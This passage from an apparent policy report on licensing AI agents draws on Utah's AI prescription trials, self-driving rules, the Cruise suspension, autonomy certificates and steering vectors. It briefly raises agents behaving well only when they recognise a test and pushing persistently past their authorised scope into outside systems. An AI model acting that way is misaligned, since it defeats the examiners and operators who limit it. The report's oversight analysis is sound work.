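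In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension and complained that the state had started it without consulting the board. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the call because doctors were still approving every renewal. The board has since set up a working group with the state's AI office. In a joint letter, the American College of Physicians asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before AI makes such decisions autonomously. The main study in Doctronic's application had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

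Utah says it does not license AI companies, but its contract with Doctronic is in practice the closest thing to a licence for an AI agent among the cases here. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state has promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct while Doctronic keeps to the contract. The contract covers only one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the state can end it at any time.

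In September 2026, a third company, Nolla Health, extended the approach to first prescriptions in a trial for mild and moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. It can choose only from approved treatments and can't prescribe pills. A serious adverse event would automatically return the system to full review by doctors.

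A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs FDA approval. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme.

### Careful and competent driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard that self-driving cars must meet before they go on the road. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The principles for judging whether it can must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law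 already holds human drivers to the "careful and competent" standard.

This is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, since crash statistics cover all drivers. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes as drivers overall, the reduction compared with them would be 64 percent. The government published draft principles in June 2026, covering matters such as hazard perception and adapting to road conditions. BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

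Under the Act, the government authorises the vehicle, and a company that operates cars with nobody in charge on board needs a separate operator's licence. A similar division could suit penetration testing, where an authority might approve an agent's configuration but refuse a licence to an operator with poor records or no one on call.

California permits self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for deployment. A company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. These stages resemble graduated driver licensing, but the DMV relies largely on the company's own tests and declarations instead of giving the car a driving test.

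### How Cruise lost its permits

The DMV suspended two of these permits in October 2023, after a crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed had ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably interfered with the video and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV received the full video ten days after the meeting, and 11 days after that it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main reasons were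 that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

The Cruise case shows that an authority can withdraw permission from a whole fleet at once, which is an advantage when every car runs the same software. But the DMV depended on Cruise for the best evidence of what had happened. The crash happened on a public street, whereas a penetration testing agent's mistake might appear only in the operator's own logs.

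### Certificates for autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy for agents in general, based on the role left to the user. The table applies these levels to a penetration test.

| Level | User's role | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggest a command when the tester asks for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Scan one part of the network while the tester works on another |
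| 3 | Consultant | Plan and run the test, asking the tester for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Ask only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Run the whole test while the user can only watch or shut it down |

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A government agency, a non-profit or a company could issue it. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick after a minor change.

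Feng and colleagues suggest testing the agent with a person, or another AI, on standby. The agent first attempts the tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. Otherwise, the tester allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level.

A low level could therefore mean either that the agent waits for permission or that it isn't good enough to finish alone. If the agent lacks skill, a better model could raise its level very quickly. The level is also a poor measure of possible harm. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator. A level 2 agent with administrator passwords could do far more damage, so a licence would have to limit both autonomy and access.

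*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring traits inside the model instead. It defines agency by how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Regulators would require tests of these traits before release, under conditions designed to make the agent misbehave. They could then cap agency for all agents and set lower limits for sensitive work such as critical infrastructure.

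The measurement would use probes, simple formulas that estimate a trait from the model's internal activity. The same approach could also adjust the trait:

new activity = old activity + α × v

Here v is the direction in the model's internal activity associated with a trait such as persistence, and α is the strength of the adjustment. A controller would change α until the probe's reading reached the permitted level. This might work even if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, because the probe measures the model's internal activity rather than its answers.

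Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs testing across different kinds of work and agents. A reading could also reach its target even if the agent's behaviour changed less than expected. Persistence is useful in a penetration test, where ARTEMIS did well partly because it kept working for hours, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is the limit of the authorised scope. A single setting for persistence might not separate the two cases.

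### Laws that approve models or products

The EU AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed uses such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component of products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems. An amendment postponed the start of these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

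The Act doesn't list penetration testing as a high-risk use. It classifies systems partly by their intended purpose, which makes its approach closer to licensing a task than approving a model would be. But the assessment covers a product that a company puts on the market. It doesn't cover which passwords a customer may give an agent or which machines the agent may attack on a particular job.

Two American proposals, neither of which is law, focus on the most advanced AI models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases such a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would let the government block dangerous models.

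Approving a model leaves much of the risk in penetration testing unexamined, because the operator chooses the software around the model and the tools and passwords it gets. Reviewing the model is still useful for dangers that don't depend on the operator, such as a tendency to attack outside systems, which every agent built on the model may inherit.

### The case against licensing

Economists have found little evidence that occupational licences raise the quality of work. The White House review *Occupational Licensing* (2015) found that stricter licensing improved quality in only 2 of 12 studies but raised prices in 9 of 11. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), by Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, examined an online market for home improvement work and found that stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

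These results apply best to work that customers can judge. A homeowner can see whether a new tap leaks, but a company may never learn that a penetration tester missed a serious flaw. Customer satisfaction also does not measure harm to others, such as a supplier whose machine the tester entered. Licensing has sometimes worked well when the danger was serious and buyers could not easily judge skill. Anderson, Brown and colleagues found in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) that early American laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent.

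Higher prices may matter less for software, since an operator can spread the cost of one exam over many jobs. Suppose an exam costs $5 million, about the price of the 29,956 runs needed to support a claim of 1 serious failure in 10,000 jobs. That would add $5 per job for an operator with a million jobs, but $5,000 per job for a newcomer with a thousand. Expensive exams would protect large companies from competition, especially if every update required another one. The authority could reduce this advantage by paying for the exams itself or by letting newcomers start with low-risk work and a cheaper exam.

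Companies that already hold licences may also gain control of the examiner. Most members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, and the board ordered non-dentists, who charged less, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law. AI examiners would face a similar risk because the companies they would examine have much of the expertise. Vendors have already written large parts of the standards for autonomous penetration testing.

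How examiners are hired can make a large difference to how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A licensing authority could assign examiners in the same way, although there may be few independent ones.

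A licence can also make customers less careful. Suppose unlicensed agents cause a dangerous error in 1 job out of 1,000, but customers watch them and stop 80 percent of the errors. Harm then occurs in 1 job out of 5,000. If licensing halved the error rate but customers stopped watching, harm would occur in 1 job out of 2,000, which is worse. Utah tries to prevent this by stating that its agreements are not endorsements and by restricting how companies advertise them. It is unclear how many patients notice the distinction.

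### Liability, insurance and technical limits

A government could make companies pay for the harm their agents cause, instead of deciding in advance who may run an agent. This gives companies a reason to prevent dangers that no examiner thought of, and it doesn't keep newcomers out. It works less well when victims can't trace the harm or the company can't afford to pay. If an agent causes $50 million of damage and the company running it has only $1 million, the victims bear most of the loss and the company has too little reason to be careful.

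Compulsory insurance would help with this. Boddy and Joseph suggest higher premiums for agents with more agency, unless the operator adds safety measures. But an insurer would have as much difficulty as an examiner in estimating how often rare failures happen. Suppose each serious failure costs $10 million. If 1 in 10,000 jobs fails, the expected cost is $1,000 a job. After 1,000 jobs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.3 percent, which would put the expected cost at about $30,000 a job. If a thousand copies of an agent failed at once, the claims would total $10 billion, more than many insurers could pay.

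Technical limits, such as Nolla's approved treatments or a filter that blocks all traffic to unauthorised addresses, restrict what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. They work whether or not the agent recognises that it is being tested. However, they can't make an agent find more flaws or stop harm that looks like permitted work. For example, an agent can crash a server that it is authorised to test.

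These measures can be combined. Utah requires companies in its trials to carry insurance or self-insure, bars them from broadly disclaiming liability, and excludes controlled substances. Before licensing a penetration testing agent, an authority could likewise require a tested address filter and enough insurance, which would let it rely less on the exam.

### Who would bear the penalties?

Because an AI agent has no career to lose, penalties can only influence the people and companies behind it. Revoking permission for one configuration might have little effect on them if the operator could switch to another model the next day.

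Losing the right to operate was worse for Cruise than the fines. It agreed to pay about $2.1 million in total to California's Public Utilities Commission, the federal road safety agency and federal prosecutors. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after the suspension. Britain's Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, and the manager whom the company names as responsible can be liable as well as the company.

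In Utah, part of the risk falls on a human doctor, whose name and licence number appear on every renewal. This gives patients someone to hold responsible. But in stage 3, a doctor who reviewed 5 percent of 10,000 monthly renewals would also be responsible for the 9,500 that nobody had read. The doctor could lose their licence over a mistake in software that someone else designed.

Bressman and colleagues propose that the supervising clinician and the hospital be liable while the AI has a restricted licence or does higher-risk work, and that the developer become liable as the AI gains autonomy. This matches responsibility to control, as long as the supervision is real. But it also gives developers a reason to keep a doctor formally in charge, even if the doctor just approves several hundred decisions a day without checking them.
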